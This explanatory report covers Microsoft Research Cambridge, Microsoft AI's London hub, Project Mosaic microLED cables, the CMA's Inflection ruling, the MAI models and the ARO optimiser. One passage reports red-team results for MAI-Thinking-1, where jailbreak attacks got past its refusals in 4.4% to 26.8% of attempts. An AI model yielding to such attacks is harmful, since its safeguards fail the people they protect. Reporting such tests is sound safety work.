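# Microsoft Research Cambridge, Microsoft AI's London hub and the £2.5bn UK investment

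## What is Microsoft Research Cambridge, and what does it work on now?

Microsoft has two AI research groups in England. The older, Microsoft Research Cambridge, opened in July 1997 and is part of Microsoft Research, the company-wide research organisation, which has laboratories in several countries. The newer is the London hub of Microsoft AI, a division Microsoft created in March 2024 under Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft AI announced the London team in April 2024. A few months earlier, on 30 November 2023, Microsoft had committed £2.5bn over three years to AI data centres in the UK.

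A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Pre-training is the first, general stage of training, and post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's skills and behaviour. GPUs are the processors used to train and run most large AI models. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, which the company sells in consumer and business versions.

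### Founding and directors

Microsoft confirmed in June 1997 that its first research laboratory outside the United States would be in Cambridge. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge Gates open* (1997) put the cost at £50m and named the first director, Roger Needham, a computer scientist and pro-vice-chancellor of the university. The lab started in July with three researchers, according to Microsoft (2003). The Spokesman-Review reported that Microsoft planned to hire 25 people in the first year and that its basic research would remain centred at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

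Microsoft said it chose Cambridge to help with recruitment. Nathan Myhrvold, then its chief technology officer, wanted a lab for first-rate researchers who lived in Europe. *God save the mouse*, a 1997 article that now circulates as an anonymous repost, reports that some of the people Microsoft courted did not want to move to the American Northwest. The company was about to expand basic research from under 200 people to more than 500, and Myhrvold, who had done postdoctoral work under Stephen Hawking in Cambridge, suggested opening a second lab there. The repost is a weak source for the details, but its account is consistent with the public one.

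Needham told The Irish Times (*Microsoft's Cambridge lab still under the microscope*) that Myhrvold's instruction was to "Go and get the best people there are". The budget also included at least $500,000 a year for research outside the lab, and Needham began spending it in Ireland. Some in Cambridge were wary. According to Times Higher Education's *View from the Fens Windows*, a culture clash had seemed likely between an old university and a company the article called brash and self-celebrating.

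The lab grew despite any clash. In July 2000 Microsoft broke ground for a new laboratory building on the university's West Cambridge site (Microsoft, 2000). Andrew Herbert took over in April 2003 after Needham died, and by then the lab had 75 researchers working on subjects from programming languages and security to machine learning and computer vision. Herbert led the lab until he retired in 2011, according to Microsoft Research, and Andrew Blake also served as managing director. Chris Bishop was director by August 2016, when Microsoft Research published a video of him introducing the lab. Abigail Sellen held the post by May 2024 and Aditya Nori by March 2026. The last three dates come from Microsoft's web pages, so each of these directors may have started earlier.

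### How research becomes a product

Welcoming staff as director, Blake said the mission of Microsoft's labs was to advance the state of the art in every field they entered, move new technology quickly into Microsoft's products, and make sure those products had a future. This mission covers both new knowledge and new products, which are aims that sometimes conflict in a company's research lab.

Researchers have a good deal of say over which questions they study. Microsoft's *Senior Researcher* (2026), an advert for a post in the lab's hardware team, lists defining a research roadmap and a long-term agenda as the first duty. But the researcher must also agree priorities with colleagues in other disciplines and work with hardware vendors and Microsoft's production teams. The researcher therefore picks problems within a field already defined by the company's needs. Adverts show jobs at their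 most attractive, and outsiders cannot see how often managers overrule researchers.

The lab's staff submit papers to the same conferences as university researchers, and Microsoft lists papers at leading conferences among the preferred qualifications for the hardware post. Outsiders therefore get a fair view of the work that succeeded, but they see almost nothing of the projects that the lab dropped or Microsoft kept private.

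Research can take a long time to become a product. Needham warned readers of The Independent that the computer mouse, by then on every desk, had come out of research done 20 years before. One of the lab's older projects, InnerEye, applies machine learning to radiotherapy planning. Nori worked on InnerEye, which won recognition for its contribution to cancer care during the 75th anniversary of the National Health Service in 2023, according to Microsoft Research's *Aditya Nori*. That recognition doesn't measure the project's progress. A piece of hardware that the lab is still bringing to market is a better example, because dates and numbers are available for each stage.

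### The present programme

Microsoft Research currently lists three areas of work at the Cambridge lab. Hardware researchers design storage, networking and computing equipment for Microsoft's cloud and AI data centres. Machine-learning researchers, whose projects include the video-game model Muse, work on basic problems in science, industry and society. Research engineers build what the other two groups need. The list does not include training a general foundation model for Copilot.

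On the hardware side, Project Mosaic is a new kind of cable for connecting machines inside a data centre. A large AI model runs on many GPUs, which must constantly exchange data. Paolo Costa, who leads the project, argues that processors have improved faster than the networks and memory that supply their data, leaving expensive GPUs partly unused.

Data centres make the connection with either copper or optical cables. Copper cables use little power and seldom fail, but at these speeds they reach less than two metres. Optical cables, which carry laser light through glass fibre, reach tens of metres. But they use far more power and, according to Microsoft Research's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*, fail up to 100 times as often as copper.

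Because copper links have a short reach, Nvidia's NVL72 system packs 72 GPUs into a single rack. The rack draws 120 kilowatts, which Costa compares to 60 dishwashers. Laser links would add about 20 kilowatts, and in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one would fail every 6 to 12 hours, according to Mini Micro LED Insights' *Micro LED Optical Interconnects*, a trade-press digest of the Mosaic research.

Current links, whether copper or optical, send data over a few very fast channels. A link that carries 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) has eight channels of 100 Gbps. At such speeds the signal degrades, and the electronics that repair it consume a lot of power. Benyahya, Gomez Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic*, went the other way and used hundreds of slow channels:

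8 × 100 Gbps = 800 Gbps = 400 × 2 Gbps

Engineers had avoided this because hundreds of copper wires side by side interfere with one another. Hundreds of lasers would draw too much power, at tens to hundreds of milliwatts each, and each one adds a part that can fail. The Cambridge team replaced the lasers with microLEDs, light sources a few to tens of micrometres across that manufacturers developed for screens. Each draws a few hundred microwatts, and a 20 by 20 grid fits on less than a square millimetre of silicon.

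To send a bit through the cable, a circuit switches a microLED on for a one and off for a zero. The microLED emits light at angles of up to 90 degrees, so a tiny lens on top narrows the beam to within 12 degrees, roughly doubling the light that enters the cable. The cable is imaging fibre, a single strand with thousands of glass cores, which doctors already use in endoscopes. Light from one microLED falls on several cores, so the parts don't have to line up perfectly. At the far end, a sensor like those in phone cameras turns the light back into electrical signals.

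A microLED emits a spread of colours, which travel through glass at slightly different speeds and smear the signal. A simple analog circuit can correct the smearing at 2 Gbps, whereas a 100 Gbps channel needs power-hungry digital processing. An extra channel carries the clock signal, so the receiver needs no circuit to reconstruct the timing. Spare channels are also cheap and can take over when a microLED fails.

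The prototype had 100 channels of 2 Gbps each. According to Mini Micro LED Insights' report on the paper, the median channel got fewer than 2 bits in 100 million wrong over 20 metres, and all channels stayed below 2 in 10,000, the limit that Ethernet's error correction can handle. At 30 metres the team had to slow each channel to 1.6 Gbps. In another test, the researchers sent ordinary Ethernet traffic over the link, and the connection held when they shut down two channels.

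Some of the figures Microsoft quotes most often go further than this. The 50-metre reach comes from a simulation of a full 800 Gbps cable with 460 channels, 60 of them redundant. The reliability figure is also simulated. With 100 redundant channels, the failure rate was below 20 per billion hours of operation, which is close to copper, while laser links typically have rates in the hundreds. If the rate is just under 20, the improvement over lasers is perhaps tenfold to a few tens of times. The hundredfold gain in the paper's abstract requires more favourable assumptions, and elsewhere Microsoft Research puts "up to" in front of it.

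The estimated power budget for one end of an 800 Gbps link shows where the savings come from:

| Component | Laser cable | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 3.5 W | 0.4 W |
| Light sources and their drivers | 4.7 W | 1.2 W |
| Interface to the host machine | 0.2–2.4 W | 0.2–2.4 W |
| Control and power conversion | 1.4 W | 1.3 W |
| Total | 9.8–12 W | 3.1–5.3 W |

That is a reduction of 56 to 68%, nearly all of it from slower electronics and dimmer lights. In early 2026, Microsoft's researchers expected a smaller saving of about 50% compared with mainstream laser cables, based on lab tests and estimates of how the cable will perform in service. Even that would matter, since the industry ships tens of millions of optical cables a year.

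Mosaic grew out of research on optical switches, which Costa had joined Microsoft Research to work on. The researchers found that the switches would not deliver their full benefit without more efficient links, and they turned to microLEDs just before the pandemic. Doug Burger, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, admits that the early idea "seemed like a fantasy". Teams from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft 365, its office software, joined the work. In 2025 the paper won the best-paper award at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks.

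On 17 March 2026 the chip company MediaTek (2026) announced that it had designed a cable with Microsoft Research and others. The equipment that had covered a worktable in Cambridge now fits into a plug about the size of a big thumb. Converge Digest's *MediaTek showcases MicroLED optical interconnects* reported that MediaTek demonstrated a microLED cable at the Computex trade fair that year. Costa expects industry partners to help bring the technology to market late in 2027, which would be about eight years after the first idea. The cable will fit existing servers and switches without modification.

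### A new mission statement

The lab's description of itself has changed more than its hardware work has. The table compares the lab's May 2024 page, *Transforming the world through deep research*, with the versions online in March and December 2026.

| | May 2024 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Abigail Sellen | Aditya Nori | Aditya Nori |
| Mission | "transform the world through deep research" | the same | "invent the scientific foundations of the next generation of intelligence" |
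| Areas | Equitable AI; Future AI Infrastructure; Machine Intelligence; New Computing Experience | Hardware; machine learning; human agency, creativity and collaboration; research engineering | Hardware; machine learning; research engineering |

The new wording is narrower because "intelligence" ties the lab to AI, while "deep research" could mean research into anything. Nori led the lab under both versions, so the change of director does not explain the change of mission. The mission changed after Microsoft Research as a whole got a new head in March 2026, but nothing on record connects the two events.

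The list of research areas is better evidence of the lab's direction than the slogan. In 2024, two of the four areas dealt mainly with people: who benefits from AI, and how people work with it. Sellen's statement also put people at the centre of the lab's work. By March 2026 only one area dealt mainly with people, and by December none did. Microsoft kept the same wording for the hardware and machine-learning areas throughout this period. On paper, at least, the lab has moved away from studying users and towards machines and methods.

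It is harder to tell whether the research changed along with the text. A web page doesn't show budgets or headcount, and a group can keep its staff after losing its heading. Sellen was still at the lab in December 2026 as a vice president and distinguished scientist. Nori's biography on Microsoft's site gives the newer title of vice president but still has the old mission and lists human-computer interaction among the lab's fields. Either the study of users continues under another heading or the biography is out of date.

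### The lab's place in the company

The Cambridge lab answers to the head of Microsoft Research. Peter Lee, a former computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, held that job from September 2022. In March 2026 GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy had taken over as executive vice president, while Lee became president of Microsoft Science, a post that spans the physical, biological and medical fields and has fewer management duties. Tsyganskiy also remained the company's chief information security officer. In announcing the move, Tsyganskiy praised foundational research and said that turning breakthroughs into "real-world impact" was equally important.

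There is no public record of who Tsyganskiy reports to. The Information reported some years ago that research came under Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, but Microsoft has since reorganised its top management. The Next Web's *Nadella quietly dismantled Microsoft's leadership structure* describes a governance group of five around the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and an engineering group of roughly 35 leaders, but doesn't place Microsoft Research in either. Tsyganskiy's reporting line is harder to guess because he has two jobs and Microsoft has a separate executive vice president for security, Hayete Gallot. In Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, from March 2026, Nadella wrote that Suleyman would continue to lead the company's work on its most ambitious models and report directly to him.

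## What is the London hub, and is it still a consumer AI team?

Since it was first announced, the London hub's job has been to build language models. It was labelled a consumer team because it is part of Microsoft AI, which Microsoft created to run Copilot and other consumer products. Suleyman has not run Copilot since March 2026.

### The Inflection hiring

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. Suleyman had earlier co-founded DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google now owns, and Simonyan was Inflection's chief scientist. Nadella put them in a new organisation, Microsoft AI, with Suleyman as chief executive and Simonyan as chief scientist. It would work on Copilot and what Microsoft called its other consumer AI products and research.

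Nadella's letter to staff mentioned several other members of the Inflection team. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later understood that Microsoft had hired almost all of the team. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property but did not buy the company, so it was unclear whether UK merger law applied.

The CMA opened an inquiry on 16 July 2024, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) page. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal only if it meets three conditions. Two enterprises must stop being distinct. The businesses must be big enough, measured by UK turnover or share of supply. If the deal is already complete, the CMA must act within four months of the merger or of the important facts becoming public, whichever is later.

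The first condition was the difficult one because Inflection still existed. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* explains that an enterprise in this sense is a set of business activities and need not be a legal entity. AI products go out of date quickly unless someone keeps developing them, so the regulator saw the development team as the core of any chatbot business. It concluded that a team with the right know-how could count as an enterprise by itself. Microsoft had also acquired the intellectual property, so the former Inflection staff could continue their product plans there.

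For the second condition, the CMA used web visits to chatbots in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits, with Inflection contributing at most five percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT probably made up most of the combined share.

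On 4 September 2024 the CMA decided that the hiring was a merger and cleared it. Pi had very few UK users and had failed to gain more, and competitors could copy its main selling point, emotional intelligence, if customers came to want it. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who tried them named a feature that made them more attractive than established rivals' models. The CMA therefore saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition and did not open a second, deeper investigation. The finding that the hiring was a merger may matter for longer than the clearance because, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger*, the CMA could now investigate similar deals that are not strictly acquisitions.

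The decision also describes the people Microsoft hired. Inflection sold a consumer chatbot, but it also trained the foundation model behind it and planned to sell businesses access to that model. Microsoft AI was therefore set up to make consumer products, but its first staff had experience building foundation models.

### The hub opens

A few weeks later Microsoft announced the London hub. Jordan Hoffmann, who had worked at DeepMind and Inflection, would lead it, and the team would start in Microsoft's Paddington office. In the announcement, Suleyman said the hub would advance language models, improve their supporting infrastructure, and create tools for working with foundation models. It would work with other AI teams at Microsoft and with partners including OpenAI. He also presented the hub as an addition to the Cambridge lab and the £2.5bn investment.

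None of the three tasks is a consumer product. The announcement used the word "consumer" only for the division as a whole, so "consumer AI hub" described Microsoft AI's purpose better than it did the work in London. Hoffmann's background also points to model research rather than chatbot design or marketing. Hoffmann was the first author of the 2022 DeepMind paper known as Chinchilla, which worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training data.

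At first, the hub could not try to build the largest models. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) independently and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman told the magazine that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

### People

In December 2024 Microsoft AI added a London health team under Dominic King, who had led health work at DeepMind. Health is an application of AI, so the London operation was by then somewhat broader than the model-building hub the April announcement suggested.

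Microsoft had recruited about two dozen people from Google DeepMind, according to press reports in July 2025. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but also employs people in the United States, and it isn't clear how many of the recruits work for Microsoft in London. Only King's health team has a clear London connection.

The hub's current leadership is uncertain too. In September 2024, Jackson described Hoffmann as fronting the hub, but that was more than two years ago, and Microsoft AI has reorganised twice since. Microsoft's announcement promised a "significant, long-term investment" in the region but gave no headcount or sum of money.

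### Two changes of purpose

By August 2025 the division had its own models, including MAI-1-preview, a text model that Microsoft thought could help power future versions of Copilot. The division trained it on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. Suleyman argued that a company as large as Microsoft needed the in-house expertise to create the strongest models in the world.

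A new agreement with OpenAI then lifted the restrictions. On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the superintelligence team, which he would lead. Its stated goal was "humanist superintelligence", his name for extremely capable AI that stays under human control. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Simonyan and other core leaders and researchers would shift their focus to the new team. The team was more than a side project, because these were the division's main model builders.

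The second change came on 17 March 2026, when Nadella combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot in one organisation. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap senior vice president who had run product and growth at Microsoft AI, took charge of the Copilot experience and began reporting directly to Nadella. Suleyman remained responsible for the models. In a message to staff, which Microsoft edited slightly before publishing, he wrote that the change would let him put all his energy into superintelligence and deliver models for the company over the next five years.

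The split was only partial. Andreou kept a secondary reporting line to Suleyman, who planned to stay involved in much of Microsoft AI's daily work. Both also joined a five-person Copilot leadership team with Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna, who ran the Microsoft 365 apps and the Copilot platform. Nadella wrote that he and Suleyman had worked on the plan for some time, but outsiders can't check whether Suleyman wanted to give up Copilot or simply accepted losing it.

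Either way, the division was no longer organised around consumers, though they would still use its models through Copilot. Nadella wanted models that met the needs of businesses and cost Microsoft less to run, and Suleyman promised versions tuned for business use that would improve products across the company.

Microsoft also recruited Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, to the superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. All three kept their university positions, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. By August 2026 Farhadi was leading the team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), which described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November, when *Really, really nervous*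 (Abhijith M B, 2026) covered his warnings about AI that improves AI. The team that the London hub recruits for therefore has a leader with strong ties to Seattle, near Microsoft's headquarters.

### What the hub recruits for

Job adverts are the best public evidence of what the hub does now. These four London posts were online in April 2026, all of them in the superintelligence team:

| Post | Main work |
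|---|---|
| AI networking | Design and tune the networks that join tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
| Compute orchestration and scheduling | Build the software that assigns training jobs to machines |
| Pre-training | Develop model designs and data mixtures, and oversee the main training runs |
| Software co-design | Fit models, software and chips to one another |

This is the work of building large models, from network cabling to training methods. It closely matches the hub's original remit of models, infrastructure and tools, so the hub seems to have changed less than the division around it. People hired for the pre-training post would work closely with the teams for data, post-training and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

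The scheduling advert still contains some consumer language. Microsoft begins it by describing Copilot as a personalised assistant and asks for someone who enjoys building consumer products. The duties include testing clusters of Nvidia and AMD processors and tuning software for pre-training. The opening may be left over from an older template.

The adverts show only whom Microsoft AI wanted to hire, and some of the posts may have stayed empty. The pre-training post appeared twice under the same job number, so counting adverts would exaggerate the hub's growth. The adverts also don't show who makes the decisions. An engineer in London can oversee a training run in another country, and Microsoft AI's *Member of Technical Staff, AI Networking* describes work with data-centre teams across the company. The one firm sign that the London office's physical location matters is an attendance rule.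 From 26 January 2026, staff living within 25 miles of their assigned office outside the United States had to work there at least four days a week.

### MAI-Thinking-1

The division's best-documented model is MAI-Thinking-1, introduced in June 2026. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. It has about 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 35 billion of them at a time. In half of its 78 layers, a router picks eight of 512 small networks, called experts, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This design lets the model store a lot of knowledge while limiting the computation needed for each answer.

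Microsoft AI pre-trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, computer code and other material. Dividing by the active parameters gives the amount of data relative to the model's working size:

30 trillion tokens ÷ 35 billion active parameters ≈ 860 tokens per parameter

In its smaller experiments the team mostly used 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, which it considered close to the best use of training compute by the Chinchilla standard. It deliberately used far more in the main run. Training a smaller model for longer costs more at the start, but the model is then cheaper to run, which saves money overall when many customers use it. Nadella had set the same goal of lowering running costs in March.

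The team then trained the base model on another 3.55 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code. Next, it used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The team trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and using software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and merged them into a single model.

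The division avoided distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) and kept text written by language models out of pre-training as far as it could. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* argues that a model that imitates another is harder to steer and less robust. Microsoft also has a business reason to avoid distillation, because it wants to depend less on OpenAI and a model distilled from OpenAI's would not help much.

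MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 94.5% on the 2026 edition. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, it scored 52.8%, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). The tasks covered a good range of everyday requests, but Microsoft designed the comparison with Surge, which supplied the raters.

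MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on one test of finding and copying details in very long texts, against 95% for the best models. The team dropped the test from its priorities after finding that 1,000 practice examples could raise a much smaller model's score above 90%. It took this as a sign that scores depend more on specific preparation than on general skill. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that MAI-Thinking-1 is good with long texts.

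In safety tests, simple tricks for getting round the model's refusals worked 4.4% of the time, and attacks that adapted to its answers worked 26.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had similar rates. The team did not run structured tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Microsoft released a public preview of the model in August 2026 through Foundry, its platform for companies and developers who build on AI models. The launch material presents it as a tool for businesses that care about cost and want to know where the training data came from.

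### Where Microsoft trained it

Most of the training took place in Phoenix, Arizona, on infrastructure that Microsoft owns. For pre-training, the division used about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs at a single site. The run was easier to manage because the machines were all of the same type and close together.

With that many processors, failures are frequent, and each one can force the team to return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat work. Microsoft AI tracked the lost time using goodput, the time a run would take if nothing went wrong divided by the time it actually takes. The run reached 90% goodput and lost 51 hours. If those 51 hours were the missing 10%, the whole run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks.

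London's share of the work is unknown. The technical report names "The Microsoft AI Team" as its author and has no list of individual contributors, so readers cannot match names to offices. The London adverts overlap with the system it describes. The scheduling post, for example, involves Kubernetes and Ray, two software systems the division used to run its training jobs. London staff may well have worked on them, but anyone who answered an advert in April would have arrived too late to do much for a model that came out in June. The overlap fits just as well with a London team preparing for the next model.

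### Newer models

There have been several since. In July 2026 the division adapted a smaller coding model for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, and then built a model for Excel from it. The Excel model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and cost less to run, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026).

On 15 October, Microsoft AI (2026) published an account of its latest pre-training work. The new base model, MAI-Base-2, took 38 days to train on 16,000 GB200 GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If the earlier run did last three weeks, the new one used about three and a half times as much GPU time.

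On 17 November the division released seven more models, for uses including coding, cybersecurity and images. MAI-Thinking-1 remained its general reasoning model. The main selling point was price, and the division said MAI Code 2 delivered 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) describes the division's mission as keeping "every developer and every enterprise" at the frontier, and opens with a pitch about companies that want to run AI agents around the clock without overspending.

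## How do the Cambridge lab and the London hub relate?

The Cambridge lab and the London hub are separate groups that report to different executives, though some of their research covers the same subjects. Microsoft has mentioned them together in at least two announcements. In April 2024, it wrote that the new hub "adds to" a UK presence that already included the lab. The hub was to work with AI teams across the company, which could include Cambridge, but Microsoft named only OpenAI as a partner. In September 2025, Microsoft said when announcing a $30bn plan for the UK that both groups contributed to British leadership in science and technology.

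Neither announcement describes joint work or a shared budget, so they don't show whether the two groups work together or how closely.

### Two organisations

| | Cambridge lab | London hub |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Aditya Nori, then Igor Tsyganskiy at Microsoft Research | Ali Farhadi's superintelligence team, then Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft AI |
| Time horizon | Long-term research questions | The next models, in short cycles* |
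| Publication | Papers with named authors, some with code | Technical and safety reports under the team's name* |
| Route to users | Product groups elsewhere in Microsoft | Microsoft AI's own models, sold directly and built into products* |

\* These entries describe Microsoft AI as a whole, because the division does not report on its London team separately.

Nadella is the only boss the two groups certainly share. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research until March 2026, is leaving the company, according to *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* (Stiffler, 2026). Lee had already handed over the labs, so his departure doesn't change who Cambridge reports to.

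The lab and the hub work on different time horizons, but the difference is easy to overstate. *Principal Research Manager/Senior Principal Research Manager*, a Microsoft Research advert for a post in Cambridge, describes an ideal candidate who spots important scientific questions "before they become mainstream", but the job also requires looking for ways to turn research into products. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) gave the superintelligence team a very distant goal, but in June 2026 he described its daily work as small teams pursuing testable goals over short periods.

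Neither group decides what goes into Copilot. Suleyman gave up Copilot in March 2026, and Ryan Roslansky, one of the five executives who then ran it, is also leaving. Millward (2026) reported in October, in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, that Microsoft was moving more staff under Charles Lamanna and Jacob Andreou. A researcher in either city who wants to change Copilot now has to convince people in another part of the company.

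### The Machine Intelligence team

The Cambridge lab's Machine Intelligence team does the work closest to the hub's. Microsoft Research's *Machine Intelligence* (2025) listed 11 people in March 2026, including Nori, who directs the whole lab. The list may be incomplete.

Some of the Cambridge team works on giving language models a memory that people can inspect and edit. An ordinary language model stores facts in its parameters, where individual facts are hard to find or correct. With an editable memory, the model could give the source of an answer and flag answers that have none, and a company could control which facts the model may use. The team develops this memory with applied scientists in Copilot's product groups.

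Other members study reasoning by creating new test problems and looking at how models handle counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The team also works on new architectures, including diffusion language models, which start with noise and refine a passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another as most language models do. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the benefits at large scale.

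A fourth line of work makes models cheaper to train and run. One method is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, cuts the memory they need by three quarters. Microsoft uses the team's quantisation software for Phi Silica, a model that runs on its Copilot+ PCs. Cambridge research can therefore reach users without being used in one of Microsoft AI's models.

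The London hub's job adverts show that its work overlaps with Cambridge's. Both groups work on model architectures, more efficient training and the networks that connect GPUs, which in Cambridge are handled by the hardware researchers. But the London adverts also include choosing training data and overseeing the main training runs, which the Cambridge team doesn't list among its tasks. Cambridge also has interests of its own, such as robotics, for which Microsoft Research was advertising posts there in July 2026.

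### ARO, a Cambridge method for training models

One Cambridge result would be directly useful to a team that pre-trains models. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new optimiser called Adaptively Rotated Optimization. An optimiser is the procedure for updating a model's parameters at each step of training.

The paper gives only Microsoft Research as the affiliation of its four staff authors, but all four are on the Machine Intelligence team's list. Microsoft Research's page *Wenbo Gong* also lists the first author in Cambridge. The other two authors, from universities in China and the United States, did the work as interns at the lab.

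A model's parameters are stored in large tables called weight matrices. For each matrix, training produces a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, or loss. AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts every parameter separately. Muon, a newer one, treats each matrix as a whole and evens out the update so that no direction dominates. ARO also works on whole matrices, but first rotates the coordinates in which it measures the gradient.

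A small example shows why rotation can help. Suppose a model has two parameters with slopes of 10 and 1, and a simple rule moves each of them one unit downhill. For small units, the loss falls in proportion to:

10 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 11

Now rotate the axes until the slope is the same along both, about 7.1 each. The rule again moves one unit along each axis, so the step is the same length, but it now points straight downhill:

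7.1 × 1 + 7.1 × 1 = 14.2

The loss falls about 29% faster for the same step length. In a real matrix, thousands of columns must share one rotation, so no rotation suits them all perfectly.

ARO finds a useful rotation in four steps:

1. It averages the new gradient with earlier ones to get a smoother estimate, M.
2. It views M in the previous step's coordinates and applies a base rule, f. It then combines the result with M to calculate a new rotation, R.
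3. It rotates M into the new coordinates and applies f again.
4. It rotates the result back and changes the weights by that amount, multiplied by a step size, η.

In symbols, where t is the current step and ᵀ means the transpose of a matrix:

Rₜ = QR(Mₜ f(Rₜ₋₁ᵀ Mₜ)ᵀ)

change in weights = −η Rₜ f(Rₜᵀ Mₜ)

QR is a standard calculation that turns a matrix into a set of perpendicular axes. The best version of ARO uses a base rule called SinkGD, which rescales the rows and columns five times so that none dominates. In tests on a small model, adding a rotation reduced the loss by more than switching between base rules did.

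ARO is designed to stop short of the rotation that gives the steepest immediate fall in loss. When the team added ten calculations per step to search for a steeper rotation, the final loss barely improved.

The researchers then compared the optimisers on larger models. They measured the amount of training against the Chinchilla rule, which Jordan Hoffmann, the hub's first leader, had helped work out at DeepMind.

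| Model | Training relative to the Chinchilla rule | Speed-up over AdamW | Speed-up over Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 1× | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Sigma, 2 billion (200 million active) | 8× | 1.36 | about 1.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4× | 1.32 | 1.13 |

A speed-up of 1.32 means that AdamW needs 1.32 steps for every ARO step to reach the same loss. ARO's steps take slightly longer because of the extra calculations. In the Qwen3 test it got through training data 3% more slowly than AdamW, so the gain in actual time was:

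1.32 × 0.97 ≈ 1.28

Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 GPUs. If the division had used AdamW, switching to ARO would have cut the run to about 30 days, assuming the same gain. If it had used Muon, the saving would have been closer to four days. Either saving would free thousands of expensive GPUs for other work or give a pre-training team time to train a better model.

These savings are hypothetical. Gong and colleagues warn against taking the speed-ups at face value or comparing them across different training systems. For the two smaller models, they tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for ARO, which if anything favoured AdamW. Tuning was too expensive for the 8-billion-parameter model, so they borrowed settings from Meta's Llama 3.1, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. The gain held up as the tests grew, but none of them used a Microsoft AI model,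 and MAI-Thinking-1, with about 1 trillion parameters, is far larger than anything in the paper. The paper gives the London hub a good reason to try ARO, but doesn't show that the hub has done so.

### AI Frontiers moves to Microsoft AI

In 2026 Microsoft AI absorbed another part of Microsoft Research, the AI Frontiers lab, which had about 50 people. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who had helped set up the lab, left along with several other founding members. In Langford's view, Microsoft AI's leaders wanted to collect more data and add computing power, while the lab wanted to look for new methods.

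Accounts differ on what happened to AI Frontiers. O’Shei (2026), in *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, described the group as dissolved. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities*, Microsoft Research said the group would continue its work under the new structure. Both could be partly right, since a group can keep some projects but lose its independence.

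Langford argued that better architectures can save a lot of computing. One example was the recursive transformer, which reuses the same layers several times and, in Langford's estimate, can halve the cost of training and running a model of a given ability. ARO offers the same kind of saving by a different method. If Langford is right about Microsoft AI's priorities, Microsoft AI might be reluctant to adopt a good result from Cambridge.

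But Langford was a party to the dispute, and other evidence suggests otherwise. Microsoft AI has advertised in London for people to develop model designs, and in June 2026 Suleyman wrote that the division tests the effect of each component it uses. He also wrote that it had built every part of its system itself, "from architecture to training pipeline to post-training". This self-reliance may be the bigger obstacle for Cambridge, because a team proud of building everything itself may be slow to adopt another group's methods.

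### Muse and Copilot

Muse, a model that generates video-game play, shows that work from the Cambridge lab can reach a Microsoft AI product without the researchers moving. It came out of the lab's research on games, which Nature published in 2025, and a related model later ran as a public demonstration in Copilot.

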